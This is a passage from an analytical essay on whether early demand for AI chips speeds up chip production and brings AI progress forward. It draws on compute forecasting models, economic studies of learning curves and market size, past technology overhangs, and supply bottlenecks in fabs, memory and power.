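The rule holds only if chipmakers keep growing at the faster rate. Suppose they instead build 30% more capacity once and then go back to growing by 10% a year. If they do this on both paths, the fast path has the extra capacity 2.5 years sooner, but the lead disappears when chipmakers on the slow path build theirs. If chipmakers on the slow path never build it, the fast path keeps a lead of about 0.6 years, as long as the extra capacity grows with the rest of the industry. If the extra capacity is a fixed block of factories, the lead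 shrinks each year. After a decade of 10% growth, the rest of the industry is 2.6 times as large, so the block adds 12% to capacity instead of 30%, and the lead is down to three months.

The boom could also end on the same date on both paths, for example because of a financial crisis. If chipmakers on both paths had already sped up, the fast path would keep its 52% advantage in compute. Its lead in years would grow from 0.7 to almost one, because the slow path would take longer to close the same gap once the industry was growing slowly.

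A bust that hits only the fast path is much worse for early use. Chipmakers on that path may have built too much capacity and then stop expanding while they wait for demand to catch up. Each year without capacity growth reduces the fast path's logarithmic lead of 0.42 by 0.26. A 19-month bust would therefore eliminate the lead, and after a two-year bust the fast path would be two months behind.

### Models in which chip supply responds to AI

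Of the best-known published models, Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework and Epoch AI's GATE let chip supply respond to AI in some way, while Maxime Riché's model of pauses and the AI Futures Model do not.

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. His best guess was 12 years if only human investment drove progress and five years if AI also automated part of the research. The median of his simulations was about three years. In his framework, AI's capabilities depend on the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) in the largest training run. Developers can raise effective compute by improving software, getting more computing power per dollar or spending more.

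Davidson splits the spending into two parts that resemble s and K in the worked model: the fraction of the world's chips that the largest training run uses, and how fast the world adds chips. He expects both to grow quickly after a "wake-up", when governments and investors realize how valuable AI is. The fraction then rises about threefold a year until it reaches a limit. Without the effects of automation, effective compute in the largest run would grow about fivefold a year at first and about 2.5-fold a year after the fraction reaches its limit. This is the same slowdown as on the fast path above.

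Davidson estimated that chip production would grow by about 22% a year after the wake-up. He considered the past growth of TSMC's revenue, the growth of munitions production in the Second World War (mostly 20–45% a year) and the time it takes to build a fab, and described his figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The market for AI chips was already growing by about 30% a year, but he gave this little weight because he wanted to estimate expansion and thought much of that growth was diversion, with AI chips displacing other chips.

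In the report, Davidson worried that a single company might buy most of TSMC's or Nvidia's output for a year and run a training run 100 times larger than any before it. In 2022 he thought the fraction of the world's chips used in one run could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and he expected that factor to shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030. Scaling up early would use up this room for growth before AI became very capable. But he added in a footnote that it might also cause the wake-up, and so bring powerful AI forward by many years. In the simulations, the wake-up comes when AI can automate a few per cent of tasks, so larger training runs bring it forward, which makes T greater than zero.

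Davidson's figures give a rough estimate of how much of T would last. World semiconductor revenue grew by 6% a year between 2012 and 2020, and computing power per dollar by about 25%. His growth rates are logarithmic, so they add up to a g0 of 0.31. With chip production growing at 22%, g1 is 0.47 at first, and about a third of T lasts. Davidson thinks research could eventually raise the growth of computing power per dollar to 88%, which would make g1 1.10, and about 70% of T would last. A push that brought the wake-up forward by two years would leave a lead of eight months at first and nearly a year and a half much later.

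Extra research spending raises the growth rate of computing power per dollar slowly, so the effect comes much later. Davidson fitted past data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research went with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. If companies start raising their annual research spending by 17% a year instead of about 5%, the cumulative total grows only slightly faster at first, and its growth rate takes about eight years to reach even 10% a year. Davidson thought this might be too pessimistic, since companies could also double their research budgets at once.

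He also includes a delay between designing a chip and selling it. His best guess is one year, which averages the delays for two kinds of design. Existing factories can make some designs almost immediately, while others need a new factory, which he estimated takes about two and a half years. Even after a new chip goes on sale, manufacturers need months or years to make enough units to noticeably change the world's total computing power.

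For the question of early use, the weakest part of the framework is the wake-up. It abruptly changes how fast chipmakers expand, but the number of chips AI companies order has no effect on that rate before or after it. Davidson says he did not model the incentives of the companies involved. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2023 that he had placed the wake-up around 2034, which already seemed far too late, and suggested that the real change was more gradual.

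Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) determines investment in chips within the model, without a separate switch. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, computing hardware, research and other capital to make consumption over time as valuable as possible. More compute automates more tasks, which raises output, and the planner can invest part of the increase in more compute.

The planner pays more for each unit of compute when expanding quickly. Let x be the compute added in a year as a fraction of what already exists. A dollar's worth of hardware then costs

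((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax)

dollars, where a and χ determine how steeply the cost rises. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, because fabs are slow to build and specialised equipment is hard to make in larger numbers. With illustrative values of a = 1 and χ = 2.5, adding 50% to the world's compute in a year raises the cost of each unit by 40%, and adding 200% almost triples it.

Because x is a fraction of existing compute, a planner who already has more compute can add a given amount at lower cost, so early investment makes later investment cheaper even if nobody learns anything from it. This benefit fades quickly because Epoch AI assumes that compute wears out or becomes obsolete at about 30% a year, which leaves only about a fifth of an early purchase after five years. Factories last longer than chips, but the model combines chips, fabs and data centres into a single stock of compute,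 which makes it impossible to separate diversion from expansion.

In the standard version of GATE, the planner has perfect foresight, so seeing AI succeed this year gives it no reason to change its plans. This is close to the case in which T is zero. Epoch AI offers an optional version in which investors don't know how much compute is needed for automation and revise their beliefs as results come in. In that version, heavy use could bring investment forward by showing that AI works. But one planner still makes all the decisions, so no chipmaker has to worry about being left with an empty factory.

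### Models in which chip supply does not respond

Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's 2023 argument. Riché treats spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as three fixed pools of possible progress, and adds up how much of each pool developers have used, in orders of magnitude. Takeoff starts when the total reaches a set level. If developers have used more of the spending pool by then, they must have used less of the other two, so takeoff begins with more software improvements left, which AI systems can find very quickly. A larger training run also leaves more machines free to run copies of the finished AI as researchers.

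Riché tested what happens if developers use up the spending pool three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed of takeoff rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year, though Riché stresses that only the relative change is meaningful. Nearly all of the increase came from the extra AI researchers, since without them the speed rose only from 25.5 to 28. If spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, spending early makes no difference to takeoff speed, just as early use makes no difference in the 1,000-fold row of the table when chipmakers do not respond.

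Riché holds the size of the spending pool fixed, although it depends on how many chips the world makes. One commenter objected that the pool doubles every couple of years as production of AI chips grows, so spending quickly gives it less time to grow. This would make early use look better than it does in Riché's results. But the commenter also assumed that early spending doesn't change how fast chip production grows. If it leads chipmakers to expand faster, early spending would add to the pool as well as using it up, and the advantage of spending early would be smaller again.

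*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will be able to do all the coding at a leading AI company. The model starts from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete and estimates how quickly compute, researchers and automation will increase that length. Compute growth is entered as a forecast, which slows as chip production and investment approach their limits. AI use does not affect compute growth in the model, which also leaves out any contribution by AI to chip research or production.

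The model is still useful for estimating how much a given amount of chip growth speeds up AI progress. In 2026 one of its developers ran it with no growth in training and experiment compute from the start of 2027, but with existing chips still in use. In that run, fully automated coding arrived in 2039 instead of 2030, so the remaining progress took about four times as long. The gap between automated coding and superintelligence grew from 1.3 years to more than five years.

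Stopping compute growth slows progress in two ways. Training runs can no longer get larger, which removes roughly half of the progress. The other half comes from better software, which researchers find partly by running experiments. The developers estimate that ten times as much compute for experiments has the same effect as 2.5 times as much research effort, and that more compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. Without compute growth, software would improve at about half its normal speed on average over the 12 years, so overall progress would average about a quarter of its normal speed.

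The delay depends heavily on the date of the halt. When the developer moved the halt to the start of 2029, automated coding arrived in March 2031, only about a year late, because researchers had already accumulated most of the compute they needed. The 2030 baseline is also out of date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the project's timelines slightly further. If automated coding is due in 2028, a halt at the start of 2027 would precede it by about as long as the 2029 halt did in the earlier run, so the delay would probably be closer to one year than nine.

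### How much AI progress depends on chips

A lead in chips is worth less if AI improves mainly through software. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* estimates that larger scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade. Software's share may be growing, since it accounts for most of the remaining progress towards AGI in most runs of the AI Futures Model. Davidson listed the seven assumptions that most affected takeoff speed in his simulations, and the growth of chip production was not among them.

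But software may depend on chips too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the input that produces new algorithms. The paper describes this assumption as contestable and states that it rules out runaway software improvement on a fixed number of chips.

In the worked model, the fast path ended up with 52% more compute, which gave it a lead of 0.7 years. If software efficiency also doubles every year, effective compute grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.60 + 0.69 = 1.29 per year. That doubling time is consistent with the studies that *GATE* draws on, which find that the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months.

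- If software improves at the same speed on both paths, the extra compute is worth 0.42 / 1.29 = 0.32 years, so the lasting lead in effective compute is about four months.
- If all software progress comes from having more compute, software is ahead on the fast path too, and the lead stays at 0.7 years.
- If half of it does, which was one participant's guess in the discussion of the 2027 halt, the lead is about half a year.

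Software gains can therefore cut the lasting lead roughly in half, but they cannot remove it while progress continues at a steady rate.

Progress may not stay steady once AI can do the research itself. The question then is how much a huge supply of AI researchers could achieve with a fixed number of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a standard formula from economics,

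Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Y is the speed of software progress, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research and K, in this formula, is compute. All three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ describes how easily thinking can replace compute. If ρ is negative, adding more thinking eventually stops helping, and Y can never exceed K × 2^(−1/ρ). Epoch AI has pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. With that ρ and today's compute, software could improve at most about six times as fast as it does now. With a ρ of −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and with a ρ of zero there is no limit.

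Forethought thinks that estimates from manufacturing overstate the compute bottleneck. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster too. More efficient algorithms would also let them run more experiments on the same chips. Software has kept improving over the past ten years even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, which have grown faster than the supply of chips. This counts against the objection that only these large experiments, whose number is fixed, really matter.

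This last argument is the most persuasive because it rests on what happened in AI rather than on an analogy with factories. But total compute was growing quickly throughout those years, so the argument does not show that total compute is unimportant. Forethought itself gives only a 10–40% chance of gaining five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year without new hardware.

If research runs into a limit, extra chips become more valuable. The limit is proportional to K, so for AI researchers working close to it, 52% more compute would make software improve 52% faster. The AI Futures developers estimate that the same increase today is worth only about 18% more research effort. If there is no limit, or a very distant one, a 52% advantage in chips is tiny compared with a 100,000-fold gain from software, and early use would matter mainly by changing when AI became good enough to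 start producing that gain.

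## What other industries show about demand and innovation

In the worked model, chipmakers expand faster because AI companies want more chips. This effect of demand is harder to show in real industries because products that improve quickly also sell well, so high sales can be a result of fast progress as well as a cause.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production during the Second World War, proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane depends on how many the factory has already built. Wright's law, in its general form, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. As a formula,

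c = c₀ × Z^(−b),

where c is the cost per unit, Z is cumulative output and b measures how fast producers learn. The fall in cost with each doubling, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). With a b of 0.32, it is 20%.

Moore's law comes from Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. People often take it to mean that chips improve by a certain percentage each year, regardless of how many anyone buys. If so, early AI demand cannot speed up that improvement, but it can if Wright's law is right.

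Sales records usually fit both the idea that costs fall with cumulative output and the idea that they fall with time. Suppose a product's cumulative output doubles every two years, from 1 million units to 8 million after six years, while its cost falls from $100 to $80, then $64, then $51. One economist could conclude that each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20%, and another that the cost falls 20% every two years regardless of output. More years of the same steady growth wouldn't show which is right, because both explanations would still fit the data.

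A change of pace can. Suppose a boom triples output in the last two years, so cumulative output reaches 16 million instead of 8 million.

| What lowers cost | Cost in year 6, steady growth | Cost in year 6, with boom |
|---|---|---|
| Only experience (Wright) | $51 | $41 |
| Half experience, half time | $51 | $46 |
| Only time (Moore) | $51 | $51 |

Even if Wright's law holds exactly, the benefit of a single boom fades. In year six, costs are two years ahead of schedule. If output then returns to its old path, the extra 8 million units become a smaller share of cumulative output, and the lead falls to 14 months in year eight and about eight months in year ten.

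Causation can also run the other way, from lower costs to higher output. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) explains this problem with a model by the economist William Nordhaus. Suppose experience has no effect, and costs fall by 10% a year for other reasons. If each 1% fall in price raises sales by 1.8%, a typical estimate for memory chips, and demand grows by another 2% a year on its own, sales grow by 18 + 2 = 20% a year (all in logarithmic rates). Cumulative output eventually grows at the same rate. An economist who assumes Wright's law would calculate b = 10/20 = 0.5 and wrongly conclude that each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 29%.

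### Weapons production in the Second World War

Lafond and colleagues looked for a case where something other than price determined demand. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what they needed for the battlefield even when it was expensive. Orders later levelled off and fell, so output did not follow a smooth exponential path. Ford's M-20 armoured car shows why this uneven output is useful to study. Monthly production peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed per car kept falling as the total number built rose.

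They used three sets of records and estimated the effects of experience and time together.

| Records | Cost reduction per doubling of cumulative output | Share of the overall cost decline due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 aircraft, ships, vehicles and plants | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

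Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. This is good evidence that demand can lower costs, because the war raised production for reasons largely unrelated to how fast any factory was improving. But the size of the effect varied widely across products. In the contract data, the effect disappeared when the analysis allowed each branch its own time trend, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out the original result.

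It is also unclear how much of the apparent learning came from experience itself. The study had no monthly data on research spending, which grew quickly during the war, so some of the learning may have come from research. Some may have come from new machinery, which an earlier study found was the main reason that shipyards building Liberty cargo ships needed less labour. The government also adjusted its payments to match firms' actual costs, which gave them less reason to economise than a chipmaker has.

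Pressure on capacity may have helped too. An economist who compared wartime aircraft plants found that those with spare capacity met new orders mainly by using it, while plants already near their limits became more productive by improving their methods, outsourcing work and reducing absenteeism. If chipmakers respond the same way, a shortage could make existing factories more productive before any new ones open.

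The main problem with applying the wartime evidence to chips is that wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs. Boeing stopped making major changes to the B-17 bomber after building 134 of the 6,981 it eventually made. The evidence is therefore about how cheaply a factory can make more of the same product, and we can learn little from it about how soon a better product will replace it.

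### Market size and new drugs

The drug industry gives better evidence on new products. A good drug creates its own market, so Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, needed changes in demand unrelated to medical science, and used the ageing of the American baby boomers. They worked out how much each age group used each category of drug and held that pattern fixed, so that only changes in population and income could alter the size of the potential market. As the baby boomers reached middle age, the market for drugs used mostly by young people shrank and the market for drugs used mostly by middle-aged people grew.

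A 1% larger potential market for drugs led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs, and 4–6% more drugs with active ingredients never before sold in the United States. These figures look large because actual sales change by more than the potential market does. Other data suggest that sales rise by about 4% when the potential market grows by 1%, so the number of new drugs grows roughly in proportion to sales.

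*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* finds a much smaller effect. It uses deaths from disease worldwide and countries' national income to isolate changes in demand, and estimates that a 10% larger market leads to only 2.5% more new treatments. On that estimate, doubling the market would bring 19% more new drugs, while a proportional response would bring 100% more. Neither figure directly measures how useful the drugs are, and Acemoglu and Linn accept that the extra drugs a larger market attracts may be less useful than the rest.

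Drug companies also seem to act on demand long before it arrives. Approval typically comes 10 to 15 years after the research, and approvals of drugs with new ingredients responded most strongly to market size at the time of approval and five years later. Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies direct their research towards markets they expect in 10 to 20 years. But an ageing population is much easier to foresee than the success of ChatGPT. If chipmakers could predict AI demand as well as drug companies can predict the number of 60-year-olds, early use of hardware would not change when they invest.

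Even firms that foresee a larger market may have reason to wait. In Acemoglu and Linn's simplest model, no company starts research early, because a rival would improve on its drug before the market had grown. Starting early is profitable only if rushing makes research less productive, which makes it cheaper to spread the work over several years. This seems likely for chips, since engineers cannot develop a new process in a few months however much money they have.

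Demand can also redirect research without speeding it up overall. Acemoglu and Linn cite a study of air conditioners sold by the retailer Sears. Between 1960 and 1980, the air conditioners became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices rose, they changed little in price but became much more efficient. AI demand could similarly draw designers from phone chips to AI processors. That would benefit AI, but by diverting engineers from other products, much as AI demand diverts wafers.

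### What chipmakers carry over to the next generation

Memory chips are closer to AI hardware than bombers or drugs are. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992 to study seven generations of DRAM, the ordinary computer memory that manufacturers also stack to make HBM. When a chip is new, up to 90% of output can be faulty, and experience can reduce this to under 10%.

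The firms did not disclose their costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. On average, costs fell by 20% each time experience doubled. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, whether the rival was in the same country or abroad.

Little of this learning helped with the next generation. Experience with 4-kilobit chips lowered the cost of 16-kilobit chips, and experience with 256-kilobit chips lowered the cost of 1-megabit chips. In the other five cases, the effect was negligible or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When 64-kilobit chips arrived, seven firms that had never made DRAM entered the market successfully, while five others left. Since each generation lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow thought that any gains from government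 support for chipmakers would probably be short-lived.

The difficulty of separating experience from time affects their results too. Adding a time trend barely changed the average learning rate, which fell from 20% to 18%. But the estimate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1%, and the one for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. The average is therefore much more reliable than the figure for any one generation.

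Other studies find more carry-over. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found pervasive carry-over in EPROMs, a type of memory chip that keeps its contents without power. Cabral and Leiblein (2001) found that manufacturers were more likely to adopt a new chipmaking process if they had experience with the one immediately before it, but experience with older processes made no detectable difference. This suggests that N3 experience could help a company move to N2 without helping much with later generations. The result could also just mean that strong companies tend to adopt early every time.

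*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that chip yields, the share of chips that work, improve because engineers deliberately work to improve them, and not through production volume alone. Some of what the engineers learn is specific to the place where they developed the process, and the company loses that knowledge when it moves production elsewhere. A foundry that responds to high demand by running every machine at full speed, with no time for experiments, might learn less from each wafer.

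The newest evidence covers the kind of factory that makes AI processors. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, used 17,089 survey responses about wafers that chip designers bought from foundries between 2004 and 2019. Their estimate of the learning rate depends heavily on whose experience counts:

- If a foundry learns only from making the same technology, costs fall by 4.5% with each doubling of experience.
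- If it can also learn from the other technologies it makes, they fall by 12.4%.
- If it can learn from foundries in other countries as well, they fall by 22.3%.

In the third version, which Goldberg and colleagues prefer, a wafer made with one of the foundry's other technologies adds 18% as much experience as a wafer made with the same technology. That is more carry-over than Irwin and Klenow usually found, but it applies to all of a foundry's technologies, so it does not measure how much experience carries over from one generation to the next.

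Pricing explains most of the large difference between the three learning rates. Taiwan and Japan usually introduced a technology at a high price and then cut it quickly, while later entrants such as China started with lower prices that fell more slowly. Goldberg and colleagues attribute the low starting prices partly to knowledge that spread from the leaders, but they cannot rule out temporary subsidies. Some of this spread of knowledge may come from better machines, which equipment makers sell to every foundry. The data exclude memory, do not identify individual foundries and end before the AI boom.

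### The growing cost of Moore's law

Even if more demand leads to more research, each extra researcher achieves less than before. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports their estimate that research productivity in semiconductors falls by about 6.8% a year, so the industry has to increase its research by about 7% a year just to keep chips improving at the same rate.

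Moore's law continued because companies kept spending more, which they could afford because they sold more chips. It therefore looks less like a trend driven by time alone. Demand probably mattered over the long run, although Bloom and colleagues did not set out to measure its effect.

These figures also give a rough idea of what extra AI money could buy. Suppose that research gets harder as chips improve, rather than as the years pass, and that AI demand permanently raises chip research by 10%. After t years, chips are ahead of their old path by

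ln(1.1 − 0.1 × e^(−0.07t)) / 0.07 years.

The lead is only five months after five years, though it eventually grows to 1.4 years. By contrast, if companies double their research for one year and then return to their old plans, chips are almost a year ahead at the end of that year, but the lead halves over the following decade as growing research budgets make the early work less important. Both calculations assume that 10% more money buys 10% more useful research. If some of the money goes to higher salaries for the same specialists, the leads are shorter.

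The money also has to reach the right companies. Pillai (2013) studied microprocessors from 1971 to 2008 and found that progress depended largely on inventions by equipment makers such as ASML, Nikon and Applied Materials. Higher profits at Nvidia could pay for better processor designs, but they would not bring forward a finer manufacturing process unless foundries and equipment makers also had a reason to invest.

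### A search for past overhangs

*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (Heninger, 2023), prompted by the debate over pausing AI, tests the overhang argument against history. It draws on the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database and 21 case studies by AI Impacts. Heninger looked at several hundred graphs for technologies that had followed a clear trend, paused, and then grown fast enough to return to the old trend. Such a case counted as an overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, and improvements in the technology's main input during the pause explained the catch-up. Heninger found no good examples.

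The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to war work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get these engines, jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, but the record did not quite reach its old trend before stalling again. Few people were spending much on the record, and somebody might have built a jet car sooner if more had been at stake.

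The bandwidth of fibre-optic cables matches the expected pattern more closely, but the pause had a technical cause. One generation of cable required three new developments at once, while most of the others had needed only one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress, as physicists reached the limits of one design and then found a better one.

Heninger also considered outright bans. During American Prohibition, alcohol production continued abroad and industry in general became more efficient, so alcohol might have been much cheaper to make when the ban ended in 1933. Heninger could not find comparable prices, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost. Supporters of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation could make new reactors about ten times cheaper. If they believed in a full overhang, they would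 extend the 1960s cost trend to the present and expect reactors to become a million times cheaper.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the pause with strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also move to other fields, and the workers take longer to return than the investors. Finally, like RobertM, Heninger expects an input to improve more slowly when a major customer stops buying it.

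The result is a reason to doubt that a large jump normally follows a pause, but it is weaker evidence than it might seem from several hundred graphs. Most technologies never had a long pause with an outside cause that was later completely removed, so they could not have shown an overhang. Heninger found many pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but does not report how many had outside causes.

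The AI Impacts commenter who expected compute to keep getting cheaper during a pause argued, in a reply to Heninger, that many technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, but AI may be limited by compute. The land speed record is the closest historical example of what the commenter described for AI, because engines kept improving while record attempts stopped. But racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, whereas AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so the record cannot show how much chip progress would slow without AI demand.

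### Whether big advances use up later progress

The AI Impacts researcher who replied to Christiano had asked what happens after a technology jumps ahead, and compared two simple models. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on time, so a large advance comes early but does not bring later ones forward. In the other, advances arrive at random and each improves the technology by a random percentage, so a large advance brings every later milestone forward. The share f of an early gain that lasts is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

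The researcher's data fitted the second model better, because progress did not slow after large advances. But the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. A technology approaching its limits might also behave differently.

The most important omission for the overhang argument is a third model, in which each advance comes from a limited pool and leaves fewer for later. The researcher thought this model was the most realistic, but did not test it because progress in the data was not slowing. AI's share of chip production does have such a limit. The researcher's best guess was still that Christiano was right.

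### Cheaper chips or earlier ones

For chips, the strongest evidence is that making more of an existing design lowers its cost. If experience raises the share of chips on a wafer that work from 60% to 90%, each wafer supplies 50% more working chips, which increases e in the formula C = K × s × e. But this share cannot exceed 100%, and most of the gain may be worth little once a new process replaces the old one.

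Diverting capacity may not speed up even this kind of learning. When TSMC uses an N3 wafer for AI processors instead of phone chips, its cumulative N3 output does not change. AI orders do add more experience in advanced packaging and HBM, which phones hardly use. They also add experience on N3 if TSMC builds new capacity to meet them.

Goldberg and colleagues' estimates suggest how much that experience might help with the next process. Suppose AI demand raises a foundry's cumulative wafer output by 10%. If the foundry is the first to introduce a new process, all its relevant experience comes from older processes, so it starts with 10% more experience than it otherwise would. Its costs on the new process would then start about 3.4% lower (1 − 1.1^(−0.36), using their estimate of b).

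It helps if a new process starts out slightly cheaper, but that doesn't necessarily make it arrive sooner. The arrival date depends on when foundries and equipment makers do the research, and the drug studies give some reason to expect more research when the market grows. If TSMC spent all its extra AI revenue on N3 production lines, AI companies would get more chips at a lower cost, but the successor to N2 could still arrive on the same date.

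## Which bottlenecks money can relieve

AI companies can offer chip suppliers enormous sums, but some suppliers can respond much faster than others. A cloud company can rent out spare processors the same day, while a memory maker that agrees to build a factory will have nothing to sell from it for about two years.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long an AI lab has to wait for more compute, depending on how much it wants to invest.

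| What the lab needs | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

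The dollar figures are the lab's total spending on compute, so the $300 billion in the last row is not the cost of a fab. Across the table, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the lead time. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

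That delay looks too long. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so by Epoch AI's rule the last purchase should take only about two years longer than the first. The delay reaches five years because Epoch AI adds up the delays from each stage. Adding them makes sense if investors wait to see what each stage earns before they pay for another. If companies order the next stage while the previous one is still under construction, the delays overlap. By October 2026 some chipmakers wanted to order lithography machines for 2029 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), which suggests that they are not waiting.

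Epoch AI acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months, though it still expected a slowdown. It pointed out that Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days, when a project of that size normally takes one to two years. It also suggested that companies could apply for permits before they have funding, and that governments could pay for a crash programme. But Colossus is weak evidence about the bottom of the table, because none of the 122 days went into expanding chip production. xAI moved into an idle appliance factory and filled it with processors that TSMC had already made.

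### The fab capex overhang

*Thoughts on the AI buildout* argues that money is not what limits chip production, because fabs cost so little compared with what their chips earn. TSMC spent $150 billion on capital projects over five years, which paid for the N5 and N3 processes and Nvidia's advanced packaging, among other things. Nvidia used about a fifth of TSMC's capacity in 2025. If fabs depreciate over five years, Nvidia's share of the depreciation was about $6 billion, compared with its $200 billion of revenue. The gap is even wider further up the supply chain, where one year of Nvidia's revenue almost matched 25 years of research and capital spending by the five largest makers of chip equipment.

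The essay suggests that AI companies could use this money to get suppliers to build sooner, and its clearest example is gas turbines. The three largest manufacturers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines with a combined capacity of 100 gigawatts, and they invest about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. If AI companies paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. Power generation is about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so doubling its price could be worthwhile if the chips start working sooner. A manufacturer that recovers the cost of a new factory within a few years also has less reason to fear a collapse in AI demand.

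Early in 2026 one of the essay's authors interviewed Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel agreed that the EUV machines that print AI chips cost far less than the data centres that use the chips. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, and the EUV machines needed for its chips cost about $1.2 billion. But Patel thought that ASML could not supply many more of these machines this decade, however much anyone paid.

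The table sorts the steps by how quickly money can relieve a shortage. The figures for packaging and labour are rough inferences from how past shortages eased.

| When a shortage eases | Step | Lead time in 2026 | What money can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within months | Data centres | 8–12 months, about 2 years for the largest | Factory-built sections, larger crews | Power and cooling have to work before the chips can |
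| Within months | Power | Over 5 years for a grid connection, much less on site | Costlier generators, batteries | Permits and grid connections |
| Within months | Construction labour | Months | Higher wages, workers from other places | Training new electricians |
| After years | Advanced packaging | 1–2 years | Additional lines | Installing and testing them |
| After years | Leading-edge fabs | 3–5 years | Conversion of older lines, earlier installation | Construction, then installation, then ramp-up |
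| After years | Memory | About 2 years to build a fab | Purchase of existing fabs | The same sequence as for other fabs |
| After years | New process nodes | 2–3 years between generations | More experiments at once | Repeated trials on real wafers |
| After years | Chip design | About 2 years between Nvidia generations | Faster testing and corrections | Prototypes and manufacture |
| Only with early orders | EUV machines | Over a year from order, with 2027 nearly sold out | Assembly | Making the optics, delivery and reassembly |
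| Only with early orders | N3 wafers | 2–3 years of planning with TSMC | A larger share of existing output | Building more fabs |

### Data centres, power and labour

People outside the chip industry mention power more than any other bottleneck. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists energy and data as possible reasons for AI progress to slow before 2030. A new connection to the American grid can take more than five years, and buyers of the most efficient gas turbines face long queues.

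But data centres can get electricity in many ways. Patel's firm tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, which have orders for hundreds of gigawatts from data centres. Companies can also use ship engines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries. Some of these cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as an efficient gas turbine, but that adds little to the total because the chips are so expensive. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running an Nvidia H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* cites a Duke University study which found that the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year.

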